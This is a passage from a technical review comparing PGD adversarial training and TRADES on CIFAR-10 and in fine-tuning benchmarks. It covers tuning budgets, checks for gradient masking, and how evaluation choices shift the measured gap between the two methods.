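| Runs | 10 | 10 |

The search leaves out a weight decay of 2×10⁻⁴ because both methods did worse with it in every setting where Pang and colleagues tried it. The training attack takes ten steps of 2/255, except at radius 12/255, which needs steps of 2.5/255.

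PGD-AT uses 11 forward passes per batch and TRADES uses 13, compared with one for ordinary training. The 20 runs, 10 per method, therefore take about as much compute as 10 × 11 + 10 × 13 = 240 ordinary training runs of the same length. Running a 10-step attack on the 5,000 validation images after every epoch adds about 1.2 ordinary runs per model, or 24 in all. If an ordinary run takes 15 minutes, the search takes roughly 66 hours on one machine.

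The best settings then need repeats. Training three settings per method with two more random seeds adds 12 runs. Including validation, these take as much compute as about 160 ordinary runs, or another 40 hours. Without the repeats, a lead of half a point is very weak evidence that one method is better.

Searching one setting at a time would take fewer runs, only six per method. Five would cover the radius or β, and one would test the second weight decay at the best value found. This works if the best weight decay is the same at every radius or β, but there is some reason to doubt that such settings are independent.

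In *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness*, Duesterwald, Murthi and colleagues (2019) ran PGD training while jointly varying the training radius and the share of each batch replaced with adversarial images (100% in PGD-AT). They trained 50 combinations on MNIST and 50 on SVHN, ten times each, and tested at a fixed radius. The best region differed between the two datasets. On SVHN, robust accuracy had several separate peaks, so a search that varied only one setting could easily have ended on a low peak.

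Their SVHN results also show why the selection rule should include clean accuracy. At a test radius of 0.03, the model with the highest robust accuracy had 40.0% robust and 70.9% clean accuracy. When they considered only models whose clean accuracy was at most 14 points below that of ordinary training, the search found one with 38.3% robust and 85.6% clean accuracy, a loss of 1.7 points in robust accuracy and a gain of 14.7 points in clean accuracy.

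Duesterwald and colleagues compared three ways to choose which combinations of settings to try: an even grid, random choice, and using earlier results to pick the next one. All three came close to their best result after about 50 combinations, and random choice did best when only a few could be tried. By that standard, ten runs per method is a bare minimum, although some of those 50 combinations used settings that we could now rule out from published results.

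Doing the whole search on ResNet-18 and then training a wide network with only the best settings would save a lot of compute, but it is risky. In the matched comparisons above, TRADES led by less than half a point on ResNet-18 and by more than 1.6 points on WRN-34-10, so the margin on the small network was a poor guide to the margin on the larger one.

### Practice in recent papers

Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025) followed much of this protocol in *Does simple trump complex?*. They compared two other training methods that enlarge the distance from each image to the decision boundary: a simple loss by Elsayed and colleagues, and a more elaborate method called DyART. They used one network throughout, set aside 5,000 CIFAR-10 images for validation, and kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on 1,024 attacked validation images. The sampling error with so few images is about 1.5 points,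 but all the checkpoints were tested in the same way.

The searches were not equal. For the simple loss, Brooks and colleagues tried all 36 combinations of three learning rates, three batch sizes and four weights on the extra term. For DyART, which is much slower, they made short trial runs with 15 combinations and fully trained the best ten. They took DyART's own settings, including the weight on its extra term, from the original paper without a search.

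They also chose between models by accuracy under APGD-CE, the cross-entropy attack in AutoAttack. A search that relied on this attack alone would have picked a model with almost no robustness. A variant of the simple loss scored 49.26% under APGD-CE, compared with 33.52% for DyART, but it scored only 0.13% under the full AutoAttack, where DyART scored 33.24%.

Equal tuning takes many training runs when a paper compares many methods. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (Wang and Liu, 2025) compares a new training method with four common baselines, including PGD-AT and TRADES, and with 12 more recent methods. A ten-run search for each of those 16 would take 160 training runs for a single network and dataset, before any repeats. This makes it tempting to use published defaults such as β = 6 instead.

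Two papers are too few to show how common equal tuning was in 2025 and 2026, or how often researchers left β at 6, but a reader can quickly check any particular paper. If its results table has one row for TRADES and the text mentions no search over β, the new method has beaten TRADES at only one value of β. Similarly, if PGD-AT was trained only at the target radius, the new method has beaten it at only one training radius. A weight decay of 2×10⁻⁴ for either baseline is also a reason to expect that it could have done better.

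## Checking that the measured robustness is real

A tuning search ranks models by their accuracy under an attack, but a model can score well just because the attack fails to find its errors. TRADES occasionally produces such a model under settings that normally work, and a search that relies on PGD may then rank it first.

### Gradient masking

PGD searches for adversarial examples using only the gradient. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) adopts the definition that a network has masked gradients if they are not useful for making adversarial examples. On such a network, PGD misses adversarial examples that exist, so the reported robust accuracy is too high.

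The gradient can shrink to almost nothing, for example when the loss is cross-entropy and the network is extremely confident. Croce and Hein attacked a published CIFAR-10 model whose gradient was zero for nearly every input value. PGD found far more errors once they divided the model's raw scores by a constant.

In other networks the gradient is large but leads PGD away from an error. Suppose an image has one pixel, which an attack can change by up to 8. As the change goes from 0 to −8, the loss rises slowly and the network still classifies the image correctly. In the positive direction, the loss falls until +3, then rises steeply, and the network misclassifies the image at +6. PGD starting at 0 moves to −8 and stays there, so the evaluation counts the image as robust. Starting at +5 would have found the error, and so would an attack that tried several values.

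Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from a 2018 conference and found that seven relied on missing or misleading gradients. Their new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. PGD-AT was one of the other two, and they saw no sign of masking in it. They list five symptoms:

- A single-step attack succeeds more often than one with many steps.
- An attack without access to gradients succeeds more often than one with access.
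- Random sampling within the radius finds errors that PGD misses.
- A larger radius does not make the attack succeed more often.
- The attack still fails on some images when the radius has no limit.

A weak attack during training can cause gradient masking. According to Gowal and colleagues, training with fewer than 7 attack steps often produces networks with masked gradients unless the researcher takes special care. PGD-AT and TRADES normally use 7 or 10 steps.

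### How a weak attack changes the gap between the methods

A weak attack can distort a comparison even without masking. Arani, Sarfraz and Zonooz (2020), in *Adversarial Concurrent Training*, trained both methods with three random seeds each and attacked the networks with more and more PGD steps. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, going from 20 to 1,000 steps lowered robust accuracy from 50.5% to 47.5% for PGD-AT and from 53.8% to 52.1% for TRADES. TRADES's lead grew from 3.3 to 4.6 points. It also grew on CIFAR-100 and on a wide network, though in one case by only 0.1 points. Nearly all of the decline in accuracy came in the first 100 steps.

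Gowal and colleagues tested their networks with 40-step PGD on the margin between class scores, then with a much stronger set of attacks. The two methods tied at 53.9% under PGD, but TRADES led by 1.1 points under the stronger attacks. When they added unlabeled training images, PGD-AT led by 0.35 points under PGD but trailed by 1.04 under the stronger attacks. The weaker test made TRADES's advantage disappear or reverse, whereas the cross-entropy attack in Croce and Hein's earlier comparison made one look too large. The direction of the error depends on the attack and the networks, so subtracting a fixed amount from one method's score can't correct it.

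These shifts are about a point and a half or less. A masked network can be wrong by much more.

### TRADES runs with inflated scores

*Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) reports that some TRADES runs scored far higher under 10-step PGD than under AutoAttack, while other runs with identical settings had an ordinary gap. The outcome therefore depends partly on chance, so copying settings that worked for someone else doesn't rule out a large gap.

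The study counts a run as unstable if its accuracy under 10-step PGD is more than 8 points higher than its accuracy under Square Attack, AutoAttack's gradient-free component. In a healthy network, accuracy is lower under PGD, because Square Attack uses less information and finds fewer errors. Zhang and colleagues' original TRADES model scored 3 points lower under 20-step PGD than under Square Attack, which is 11 points from the threshold for instability.

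AutoAttack includes Square Attack, so a network's accuracy under AutoAttack can't be higher than under Square Attack. Every run that the criterion classes as unstable therefore also loses more than 8 points between 10-step PGD and AutoAttack. For comparison, the PGD-AT networks that Pang and colleagues trained with different weight decays lost between 3.0 and 4.4 points.

The share of unstable runs was not fixed. It tended to rise with:

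- a smaller β
- a smaller batch size
- a higher learning rate
- more classes, as in CIFAR-100 compared with CIFAR-10.

Several of these conditions come up in ordinary tuning. Halving the batch size because TRADES needs more memory makes an unstable run more likely. A β scan has to include low values to show how TRADES performs at high clean accuracy, and a learning-rate search has to include high rates. The study used only ResNet-18, so it provides little evidence about how often the problem occurs on wide networks.

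### The explanation and the remedy

The study attributes the inflated scores to gradient masking and compares the TRADES penalty with logit pairing, an older defense. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) trained networks to give similar raw scores to a clean image and its attacked version, which raised accuracy under PGD on ImageNet from 1.5% to 27.9%. But *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) found that two related methods, which use no adversarial examples in training, made PGD's search harder without making the networks robust. Adversarial logit pairing did not greatly improve on adversarial training alone.

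The TRADES penalty compares the model's prediction on the original image with its prediction on the one perturbed image that PGD finds. An update can reduce the penalty as intended, by making predictions stable throughout the allowed region. It can also reduce the penalty by reshaping the loss so that PGD ends at a harmless image. The training loss can be equally low in both cases.

The study's main diagnostic is the first-order stationary condition, or FOSC, which measures how far the attack is from a point where the gradient gives it nothing more to gain. For an L∞ radius $\epsilon$, with $\delta$ for the change that the attack found and $g$ for the gradient of the loss there,

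$$\mathrm{FOSC} = \epsilon\,\|g\|_1 - \langle \delta, g\rangle,$$

where $\|g\|_1$ is the sum of the gradient's absolute values and the last term multiplies each change by its gradient and adds the results.

For two pixels, a radius of 8 and a gradient of (0.02, −0.01), the first term of FOSC is 8 × 0.03 = 0.24. If the attack changed the pixels by (8, −8), the second term is also 0.24, so FOSC is zero and, judging by the gradient, the attack can't raise the loss any further within the radius. If it changed them by (8, 2), the second term is 0.14 and FOSC is 0.10, so the loss could still rise by an estimated 0.10 within the radius.

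A high FOSC suggests that the attack isn't converging, as expected on a very uneven loss surface. Computing it takes little extra work because the attack already computes gradients. However, FOSC can't detect masking caused by vanishing gradients, because both of its terms are then zero and a completely ineffective attack appears to have converged perfectly.

Some unstable runs in the study returned to normal later in training, which suggested that the instability could be remedied by monitoring FOSC and adding Gaussian noise to the training images whenever it exceeds a threshold. The noise is meant to push the network out of the masked state without changing the rest of training. Retraining with another seed or moving to safer settings, such as a larger batch, is simpler. Adversarial weight perturbation, which also trains the network to withstand small changes to its weights, did not solve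 the problem.

In a comparison, PGD-AT should get the same noise rule. Otherwise any gain from the noise would count in favor of the TRADES loss.

### Is PGD-AT affected too?

*Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* does not train or test PGD-AT, so it can't show that PGD-AT is safer than TRADES. Some indirect evidence suggests that PGD-AT is usually fine. Athalye and colleagues found that the evaluation by Mądry and colleagues had covered all five symptoms, and ten PGD-AT runs by Gowal and colleagues gave very similar results under strong attacks. But neither group was looking for rare failures at small batch sizes or high learning rates. A direct test would train both methods with the same seeds at the settings where TRADES fails most often.

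*Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) appears to contradict the finding about TRADES. It states that neither PGD-AT nor TRADES models suffer from masking, because PGD and stronger attacks work equally well on them. Even with strong label smoothing, which might be expected to cause masking, it found only a modest loss of real robustness, from 52.8% to 51.9% for TRADES. This is good evidence about the models it attacked, but it doesn't rule out a fault that affects only some runs, since a few published models could easily all be unaffected.

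*Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, repeats the explanation that certain hyperparameters trigger masking in TRADES, citing the 2024 study without replicating it. Estimates of how often the problem occurs are therefore provisional.

### The checks, in order

The symptoms above suggest an order for the checks, starting with the comparison most likely to reveal an unstable TRADES run. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives much of the general advice.

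1. **Compare PGD with AutoAttack.** Use the same images and the target radius for both. A difference of 3 or 4 points is common on CIFAR-10, and one above 8 needs an explanation. The gap alone doesn't prove masking, because AutoAttack also uses better losses and step sizes.

2. **Look for a gradient-free attack that beats a gradient-based one.** Run Square Attack separately on all the images. AutoAttack's usual mode doesn't give its score on the full set. Carlini and colleagues also recommend comparing image by image, because equal averages can hide errors that only Square Attack finds. The test is less clear on MNIST, where *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2020) found Square Attack stronger than 500-step PGD against most defenses. On CIFAR-10 it was usually weaker.

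Adversarial examples made on another network provide a second test that doesn't use the model's own gradients. These examples should fool the model less often than examples made on the model itself. Arani and colleagues found this pattern for both methods on CIFAR-10. Examples made on a TRADES network fooled PGD-AT on 35.9% of images, compared with 49.5% for examples made on a PGD-AT network. Examples from PGD-AT fooled TRADES on 35.8% of images, compared with 46.5% for examples from TRADES.

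3. **Raise the number of steps.** Double it until accuracy stops falling, and try several step sizes and random starts. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) gives an example of a stable result. A network trained with TRADES and weight perturbation scored 59.22% at 20 steps and 59.08% at 500. A flat curve is reassuring only together with the previous check, since 500 steps can follow a misleading gradient to the same wrong place as 20.

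4. **Raise the radius until accuracy falls to zero.** At an L∞ radius of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same solid gray, so no classifier can do better than guessing. With no limit, an attacker can replace the image with one from another class, and accuracy should reach zero. If it levels off well above that, the attack is failing. A constant classifier is an exception. On CIFAR-10 it gets 10% right at every radius, because it never changes its answer, so check clean accuracy before blaming the gradients.

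5. **Repeat over seeds, and test every network that counts towards the result.** If one run in ten were unstable, three seeds would all look normal 73% of the time. Three good runs therefore don't certify a setting, and a fourth network still needs its own AutoAttack test. Report how many runs failed. Replacing failed TRADES runs without saying so gives TRADES extra attempts and hides a cost of using it.

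Passing all five checks doesn't prove that a network is robust. Researchers had begun to treat the five symptoms as a sufficient test, and Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn against this in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, which focuses on defenses that add random noise to the network. Carlini and colleagues give a similar warning about their own, longer checklist and advise designing attacks for the particular defense. For TRADES, that could mean starting PGD from the changes that Square Attack found, to see whether the gradient helps improve the attack from there.

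### How a β scan can select a masked network

Checking only the final model is not enough, because the search may already have discarded good models. The made-up scan below shows how this can happen. All figures are validation accuracies in percent. The run at β = 1 is unstable.

| β | Clean | 10-step PGD | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87 | 57 | 47 | 40 |
| 3 | 84 | 51 | 56 | 48 |
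| 6 | 81 | 53 | 57 | 50 |

The network trained with β = 1 has the lowest robust accuracy of the three, but a researcher who looks only at the first two accuracy columns will choose it because it seems best on both clean and robust accuracy. If a PGD-AT network scored 85% clean, 52% under PGD and 48% under AutoAttack, the chosen TRADES network would be 5 points ahead under PGD but 8 points behind under AutoAttack. Testing only the chosen network with AutoAttack would reveal its low score, but the researcher might then conclude that TRADES works poorly, even though the networks at β = 3 and β = 6 were sound.

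Gradient masking can also mislead checkpoint selection within a single run. Suppose a network is masked for three epochs and then recovers. Its PGD accuracy jumps during those epochs. If early stopping, which protects against robust overfitting, selects the checkpoint with the highest PGD accuracy, it will select one from those epochs, even though the network from the last epoch is better. Robust accuracy also rises sharply after a learning-rate cut, so a jump doesn't prove masking, but a real improvement should also show up under Square Attack.

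Gowal and colleagues warn that strong evaluation also matters on the validation set used for early stopping. Switching the validation attack's loss from cross-entropy to the margin between class scores helps when the model's extreme confidence has shrunk the gradient. It may not help when the loss surface is uneven, because the attack still follows local gradients.

Running Square Attack after every epoch would be slow, because 5,000 attempts per image on 1,000 images take up to 5 million forward passes, while 10-step PGD takes about 10,000 forward and backward passes. A practical compromise is to save several checkpoints per run, rank them with PGD, and test the top ones with AutoAttack and a separate run of Square Attack on 1,000 validation images. The sampling error is about 1.6 points, small enough to detect an 8-point gap. If a checkpoint fails, the next one in the ranking is tested,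 and the same rule applies to PGD-AT. With this check in place, low values of β can stay in the scan.

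## How the tuned methods compare

When both methods use the same network, schedule, stopping rule and strong final attack, TRADES is usually about one point more robust than PGD-AT on CIFAR-10 and somewhat less accurate on clean images. The best evidence comes from Gowal and colleagues, who trained more than 150 networks in 2020 to see which training choices affect robustness. TRADES also came out ahead in a much larger 2025 benchmark, but that benchmark tested a different task, and its margins are so large that the loss alone probably doesn't explain them.

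### A controlled comparison on CIFAR-10

Gowal and colleagues trained WRN-28-10 for 200 epochs with a batch size of 128 and a weight decay of 5×10⁻⁴. They cut the learning rate tenfold halfway through training and again at three quarters. During each run they attacked 1,024 held-out images with 40-step PGD and kept the most robust checkpoint. The final test combined two APGD attacks with MultiTargeted, which aims at each wrong class in turn. On a published model, this test and AutoAttack gave nearly the same robust accuracy (53.38% and 53.42%).

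At a radius of 8/255, PGD-AT reached 84.85% clean and 50.80% robust accuracy, and TRADES reached 82.74% and 51.91%. Adding 500,000 photographs labeled by an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier raised PGD-AT to 90.93% and 58.41%, and TRADES to 88.36% and 59.45%. Without the added photographs, TRADES had 1.1 points higher robust accuracy than PGD-AT and 2.1 points lower clean accuracy. With them, the differences were 1.0 and 2.6 points.

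Gowal and colleagues found that TRADES outperformed PGD-AT when both used early stopping. They therefore reject Rice and colleagues' claim that PGD-AT with early stopping matches the best methods. Rice and colleagues' comparison probably used different weight decay for the two methods.

The PGD-AT figures are averages over ten networks, whereas each TRADES figure comes from the better of two, chosen on the validation images. This favors TRADES, but only slightly. Robust accuracy varied between the ten PGD-AT runs with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, and picking the better of two such runs adds about 0.13 points on average, or less if the choice is based on validation images. TRADES leads by 1.1 points, nearly five standard deviations, so a lucky run is unlikely to explain the lead unless TRADES varies much more than PGD-AT.

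Clean accuracy is less certain. Its standard deviation over the ten runs was 1.20 points, so a single pair of networks could easily show a gap one point larger or smaller than the true one. The comparison also doesn't vary β, so it covers only one of the many balances between clean and robust accuracy that TRADES can reach.

### Tuning the radius for both

Gowal and colleagues also trained networks with both methods at radii 10% and 20% above the target and tested every network at 8/255. Each cell lists clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, in percent.

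| Training radius | PGD-AT | TRADES | PGD-AT, extra images | TRADES, extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 84.85 / 50.80 | 82.74 / 51.91 | 90.93 / 58.41 | 88.36 / 59.45 |
| 8.8/255 | 82.13 / 51.65 | 82.93 / 52.80 | 90.16 / 58.72 | 86.86 / 59.21 |
| 9.6/255 | 83.60 / 51.81 | 81.85 / 52.50 | 89.39 / 58.77 | 85.79 / 58.64 |

How the methods compare depends on whether training includes extra images. Without them, PGD-AT at 9.6/255 comes within 0.1 points of TRADES at 8/255 and has higher clean accuracy. With extra images, the larger radius helps PGD-AT less, and TRADES still leads by 0.68 points.

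According to the main text of the paper, PGD-AT can close the gap in this way, but TRADES does not gain similarly from a larger radius. The appendix figures, which fill the TRADES columns above, are more mixed. With extra images, TRADES gets worse as the radius grows. Without them, increasing the radius from 8/255 to 8.8/255 raises its robust accuracy by 0.89 points and barely changes its clean accuracy.

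Tuning the radius equally for both methods therefore brings back the gap between them. Without extra images, the best TRADES network has 52.80% robust accuracy and the best PGD-AT network 51.81%. TRADES is 0.99 points higher, but its clean accuracy is 0.67 points lower. A search that tunes the radius for PGD-AT shouldn't save compute by fixing TRADES at the target radius. Adding one TRADES radius of about 9/255 would avoid most of the problem.

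If TRADES runs vary as much as PGD-AT runs, the difference between two single networks has a standard deviation of about 0.33 points without extra images and 0.35 with them, so the lead of 0.99 is only about three standard deviations and the lead of 0.68 only about two. The clean accuracy of PGD-AT also falls at 8.8/255 and rises again at 9.6/255, which is hard to explain except by chance. Several networks per cell would show whether the leads are due to chance, but the paper has them only for PGD-AT at 8/255.

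### The attack or the update

TRADES and PGD-AT use different attacks to make the training examples and different losses to update the weights. To separate the effects of these two differences, Gowal and colleagues combined each loss with three attacks. The first attack maximizes cross-entropy, as in PGD-AT, the second maximizes the KL divergence, as in TRADES, and the third maximizes the margin of the highest-scoring wrong class over the correct one. Each cell again gives clean and robust accuracy, with training and testing at a radius of 8/255.

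| The attack maximizes | PGD-AT update | TRADES update | PGD-AT update, extra images | TRADES update, extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 84.85 / 50.80 | 83.01 / 52.76 | 90.93 / 58.41 | 89.12 / 58.98 |
| KL divergence | 88.21 / 48.53 | 82.74 / 51.91 | 91.86 / 56.89 | 88.36 / 59.45 |
| Margin | 85.12 / 48.79 | 81.60 / 51.28 | 90.01 / 55.18 | 86.88 / 57.82 |

The TRADES update gives higher robust accuracy in every row, with and without extra images, so its advantage does not depend on using TRADES's own attack. Without extra images, replacing that attack with PGD-AT's cross-entropy attack raises TRADES's robust accuracy by 0.85 points. With extra images, the same change lowers robust accuracy by 0.47 points but raises clean accuracy by 0.76 points.

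PGD-AT does depend on its attack. With the KL attack, its clean accuracy rises by 3.4 points and its robust accuracy falls by 2.3. The KL attack searches for the image that changes the prediction most, which may not be the one with the highest cross-entropy, the loss that PGD-AT minimizes. The network therefore probably trains on examples with lower cross-entropy, which would have much the same effect as a smaller radius.

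A weak test can also mislead a search that includes the margin attack. Under 40-step PGD, the PGD-AT network trained with this attack had the highest robust accuracy of the six networks trained without extra images, at 54.72%. Under the strong attacks, its accuracy fell to 48.79%, the second lowest of the six. The drop was slightly larger with extra images. Gowal and colleagues interpreted this as gradient masking and found it milder with the TRADES update.

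### The loss beside other choices

Changing the loss can improve robustness over PGD-AT, but other changes can help as much or more. The table shows the effect of one change at a time, starting from the PGD-AT baseline on WRN-28-10 without extra images.

| Change | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.85 | 50.80 | |
| SiLU activation instead of ReLU | 85.60 | 51.40 | 0.60 |
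| Batch size 512 | 83.31 | 51.68 | 0.88 |
| Training radius 9.6/255 | 83.60 | 51.81 | 1.01 |
| TRADES loss | 82.74 | 51.91 | 1.11 |
| Weight averaging | 84.91 | 52.31 | 1.51 |
| WRN-34-20 | 87.32 | 52.91 | 2.11 |
| 500,000 extra images | 90.93 | 58.41 | 7.61 |

SiLU is a smooth alternative to ReLU, the usual activation function. WRN-34-20 has about five times as many parameters as WRN-28-10. The run with extra images also used larger batches and a longer schedule, so the images may account for only part of its gain.

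Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the weights, $\theta'$, and updates it after every training step:

$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta.$$

The final model uses the averaged weights $\theta'$. The table shows the result for $\tau = 0.9975$, the best of nine values. With extra images, the best value was 0.995, which raised robust accuracy by 0.73 points, while 0.999 lowered it by 1.25 points. Averaging also makes early stopping easier, because robust accuracy stays near its peak for about 25 epochs instead of dropping soon after a learning-rate cut.

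Gowal and colleagues ran this experiment with PGD-AT only. PGD-AT with averaging beats TRADES without it by 0.4 points of robust accuracy and 2.2 points of clean accuracy, so a paper that averaged only PGD-AT would reverse the ranking. These figures don't show how much averaging would improve TRADES on the same network. Both methods might gain equally, or TRADES might gain less because it already provides some of the same benefit.

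The same uncertainty affects the most robust networks in the study, which combine TRADES, weight averaging, SiLU and a larger architecture. The largest, WRN-70-16, reached 57.20% accuracy under AutoAttack without extra images, a record at the time. Gowal and colleagues had tested the choice of TRADES on WRN-28-10 but did not train a matching PGD-AT version of WRN-70-16.

### Fine-tuning pretrained networks

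Most people who build an image classifier today start from a pretrained backbone, a network that someone else has trained on a large dataset, and adapt it to their own images. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares the two losses in this setting. It covers 40 backbones with 5 to 90 million parameters and six datasets with 1,020 to 6,922 training images each, of flowers, pets, cars, aircraft, everyday objects and satellite views. The main protocol updates all the weights for 50 epochs.

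Both losses used the same training attack, 10-step APGD on cross-entropy at 4/255. TRADES therefore ran with the cross-entropy attack, which had helped it on CIFAR-10 when training without extra images. For each combination of backbone, loss and dataset, the researchers used 140 minutes of compute to search over learning rates, weight decay and the learning-rate schedule. They describe this as an improvement on earlier benchmarks, which had used the same settings for every model.

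The search did not tune the two settings that control the balance between clean and robust accuracy. It fixed the training radius for both losses and set β to 1 for TRADES. The stated reason for fixing β was that PGD-AT has no such weight, so tuning it would give TRADES an unfair advantage. This is a reasonable way to keep the number of settings equal, but it compares only one point on each method's curve of clean against robust accuracy. Each search also minimized the method's own training loss on validation images instead of maximizing a common measure of robust accuracy.

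The Borda score combines the results of 30 tests, five on each of six datasets. The five tests use clean images, attacks under the L∞, L2 and L1 norms (the L1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes), and common corruptions such as blur, snow and JPEG compression. In each test, a model earns roughly one point for every model it beats, and its Borda score is the total.

After 50 epochs, the ten highest of the 80 scores all came from TRADES. The researchers conclude that TRADES is better overall and that its advantage grows with network size. They also report that the losses perform equally well on attention-based networks, which process an image by relating its patches to one another, and that convolutional networks and hybrids of the two designs benefit most from TRADES.

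The table uses the published rankings to compare the two losses on each backbone. The lead is the difference in their Borda scores divided by 30, the number of tests. It shows how many places higher TRADES ranked on average.

| Backbones | Number | TRADES ranked higher | Average lead in places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 5–10 million parameters | 7 | 3 | 4.3 |
| Medium, 25–30 million | 14 | 11 | 6.5 |
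| Large, 80–90 million | 19 | 17 | 11.3 |
| Convolutional | 16 | 11 | 7.5 |
| Attention-based | 18 | 15 | 7.0 |
| Hybrid | 6 | 5 | 15.2 |

The effect of network size holds up. TRADES wins almost every time on large networks, but neither method wins consistently on small ones, where a single backbone, CoaT Tiny, accounts for the whole average lead.

The tie on attention-based networks is much less convincing. TRADES ranked higher on 15 of the 18, and its average lead there is almost the same as on convolutional networks. The researchers compared group averages, but some backbones are far better than others, and that variation can hide a difference that would appear if the two methods were compared on each backbone. Several of the 18 are versions of the same architecture, so they are not independent trials, but it is still safer to say that the averages did not differ significantly than to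 call the methods equivalent.

### Why the fine-tuning margins are so large

On the best backbone, a convolutional network called ConvNeXt, average accuracy over the 30 tests was 66% with TRADES and 53% with PGD-AT. On CoaT Tiny, it was 53% with TRADES and 20% with PGD-AT. Nothing in the CIFAR-10 experiments suggests that the loss alone could make a difference of 13 points or more.

Failed PGD-AT runs probably explain part of TRADES's advantage. The benchmark includes three versions of ConvNeXt Tiny whose ordinary pretraining used different image collections. Their average accuracies were 52%, 50% and 55% with TRADES, and 47%, 44% and 30% with PGD-AT. The version that fell to 30% was pretrained on both of the collections that the other two used separately. A sudden drop on one of three similar networks looks like training that went wrong on some of the datasets. Training may be easier to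 start with TRADES in this setting, because its clean cross-entropy lets the network learn 100 or more new classes from unmodified images, while with PGD-AT the network has to learn them from attacked ones. If so, TRADES has a real advantage for someone with few images and a small search budget, but the advantage is more in the reliability of training than in the robustness of a well-trained model.

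The scoring may also help TRADES. Two of the five conditions, clean images and common corruptions, reward ordinary accuracy, and β = 1 is a low value that favors ordinary accuracy over robustness. These TRADES networks might have a smaller lead if only L∞ robustness were measured. The attacks were also weaker than usual, since the description suggests that each test image faced only one of AutoAttack's four attacks, in rotation. In the standard test, the network must classify an image correctly under all four.

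With only five epochs of fine-tuning, the advantage disappears, and each loss ranked higher on 20 of the 40 backbones. But average accuracy over the 30 tests was at most 26% in that protocol, which is too low to conclude much about finished models.

The benchmark also recommends switching losses when the backbone has already had adversarial training. On five of the six datasets, the best model with such a backbone was fine-tuned with a different loss from the one used in pretraining. However, all five backbones were pretrained with PGD-AT and fine-tuned with TRADES, so the result can't separate a benefit of switching from the general lead of TRADES. The benchmark reports the result as statistically significant, but a fair coin would give five or more heads in six tosses 11% of the time.

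### Evidence from other architectures

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* also cites an earlier benchmark as showing that TRADES is the most effective choice for training from scratch. In that benchmark, *Exploring the Relationship between Architectural Design and Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022) trained 20 architectures on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with identical settings to find out which designs withstand attacks not used in training.

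The main paper doesn't compare the losses. Its results table covers only PGD-AT, and the text mentions TRADES as a check on whether the findings about architecture still held, which they largely did. The TRADES figures are in a supplement. The study is therefore good evidence that the choice of loss does not overturn conclusions about architectures, but weak evidence about which loss is better.

Its settings would also make it a poor basis for ranking the losses, because identical settings are fair to both methods only if neither is far from its best. Liu, Tang and colleagues used the AdamW optimizer and strong data augmentation for every architecture. Their wide residual network had 89.5% clean accuracy but only 44.1% under AutoAttack, whereas Pang and colleagues got about 52% from PGD-AT on WRN-34-10 with more suitable settings.

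The study does show that a model's rank can depend heavily on the norm. A ResNet trained at 8/255 under L∞ kept 45.4% accuracy under AutoAttack in the same norm, compared with 38.2% for PVTv2, an attention-based network. Under an L1 attack, the ResNet fell to 15.9%, while PVTv2 kept 46.1%. A combined score over several norms, like the one in the fine-tuning benchmark, can therefore rank models quite differently from the usual L∞ score, which makes it a poor basis for choosing a loss when only L∞ attacks matter.

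### Leaderboards and ImageNet-scale training

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* reports that the best scores on robustness benchmarks often come from TRADES, while PGD-AT is preferred for large systems. It finds no consensus on the loss for fine-tuning, with some groups using TRADES and others PGD-AT.

A model's high rank on a leaderboard is weak evidence that its loss is better. The leaderboard that Croce and colleagues maintain had more than 120 models when they last described it, and these differ in architecture, training data and other ways. Pang and colleagues trained a WRN-34-20 with TRADES and reached 54.4% accuracy under AutoAttack. Gowal and colleagues reached 56.9% with the same loss and architecture after adding weight averaging and SiLU and changing other settings. This 2.5-point gap is more than twice the difference they measured between the two losses.

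At least one major ImageNet study used PGD-AT without comparing it with TRADES. In *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) trained residual networks, ConvNeXts and two families of attention-based networks at 4/255 with the min-max objective of Mądry and colleagues. To find the best training recipe, they varied data augmentation, weight decay, label smoothing, weight averaging and pretraining, but not the loss. Their best network, a Swin Transformer, kept more than 60% accuracy at 4/255. PGD-AT therefore works at this scale, but the study doesn't show that TRADES would have done worse.

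TRADES needs more compute and memory than PGD-AT, which is a likely reason for the preference. Liu, Dong and colleagues used only three attack steps to save time. With three steps, TRADES needs 50% more forward passes than PGD-AT, compared with only 18% more with ten. Its extra memory use often limits the batch size on large networks. The fine-tuning benchmark describes this as an obstacle worth removing, because TRADES had its clearest advantage on the largest networks in the benchmark. Those networks had at most 90 million parameters, so it is unknown whether the trend continues at larger sizes.

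### Accuracy at other radii

Two networks with the same robust accuracy at 8/255 can differ at 4/255. Liu, Dong and colleagues argue for comparing models with a robustness curve, which shows accuracy at every radius. To draw one, they find the smallest radius at which an attack on each image succeeds, then count how many images are still classified correctly at each radius. They describe two studies that disagreed because each used a single radius and the radii differed. One found attention-based networks more robust than convolutional ones, and the other found no difference.

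In the experiments by Gowal and colleagues, PGD-AT leads TRADES by 2.1 points on clean accuracy, but TRADES leads by 1.1 points at an attack radius of 8/255, so their accuracy curves must cross somewhere in between. If the gap changed at a constant rate, they would cross at about 5/255. When each method is trained at its best radius, 9.6/255 for PGD-AT and 8.8/255 for TRADES, the same calculation gives about 3/255. These estimates are rough because real curves bend. Someone who expects attacks much weaker than 8/255 could well be better off with PGD-AT, even though TRADES does better on the standard test. Attacking both trained networks at 2, 4 and 6/255 would show roughly where the curves cross, without any retraining.

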